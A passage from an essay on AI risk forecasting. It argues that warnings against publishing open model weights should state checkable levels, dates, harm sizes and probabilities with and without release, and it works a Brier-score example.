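*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends concrete, observable triggers, such as an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks. It also points out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. A warning against publishing weights therefore needs two probabilities, one if the weights are released and one if they are not.

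The table sets wording from the actual warnings beside invented wording that a scorer could check.

| What the warning needs | Actual wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| A level, with a test and a pass mark | "Highly capable" (Seger and colleagues) | 25 percent of novices finish the laboratory tasks with the model, against 5 percent without it |
| A date for reaching the level | "Will not be long" (Anthropic) | By 31 December 2028 |
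| A harm of a stated size | "An actual disaster" (Wiblin) | A million people lose power for a week |
| A period for the harm | None (Wiblin) | Within two years of the release |
| A probability with and without the release | "Substantial risk" (Amodei) | 2 percent a year with it, 1 percent without it |
| The state of the defences | None (Wiblin) | Defenders have had less than six months of private access |

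Whoever issues the warning should also name someone else to judge the result and state what evidence would link the harm to an open model.

Suppose a researcher gives a 40 percent chance that an open model will meet that laboratory standard by the end of 2028. The researcher adds that, for three years after the model's release, the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would be 0.7 percent instead of 0.3 percent. At the end of 2028, the forecast about the model would get a Brier score of 0.36 if a model had met the standard and 0.16 if none had. If a model had met it, three years without such an epidemic would lower the odds that the 0.7 percent estimate was right, rather than the 0.3 percent one, by only about 1.2 percent.
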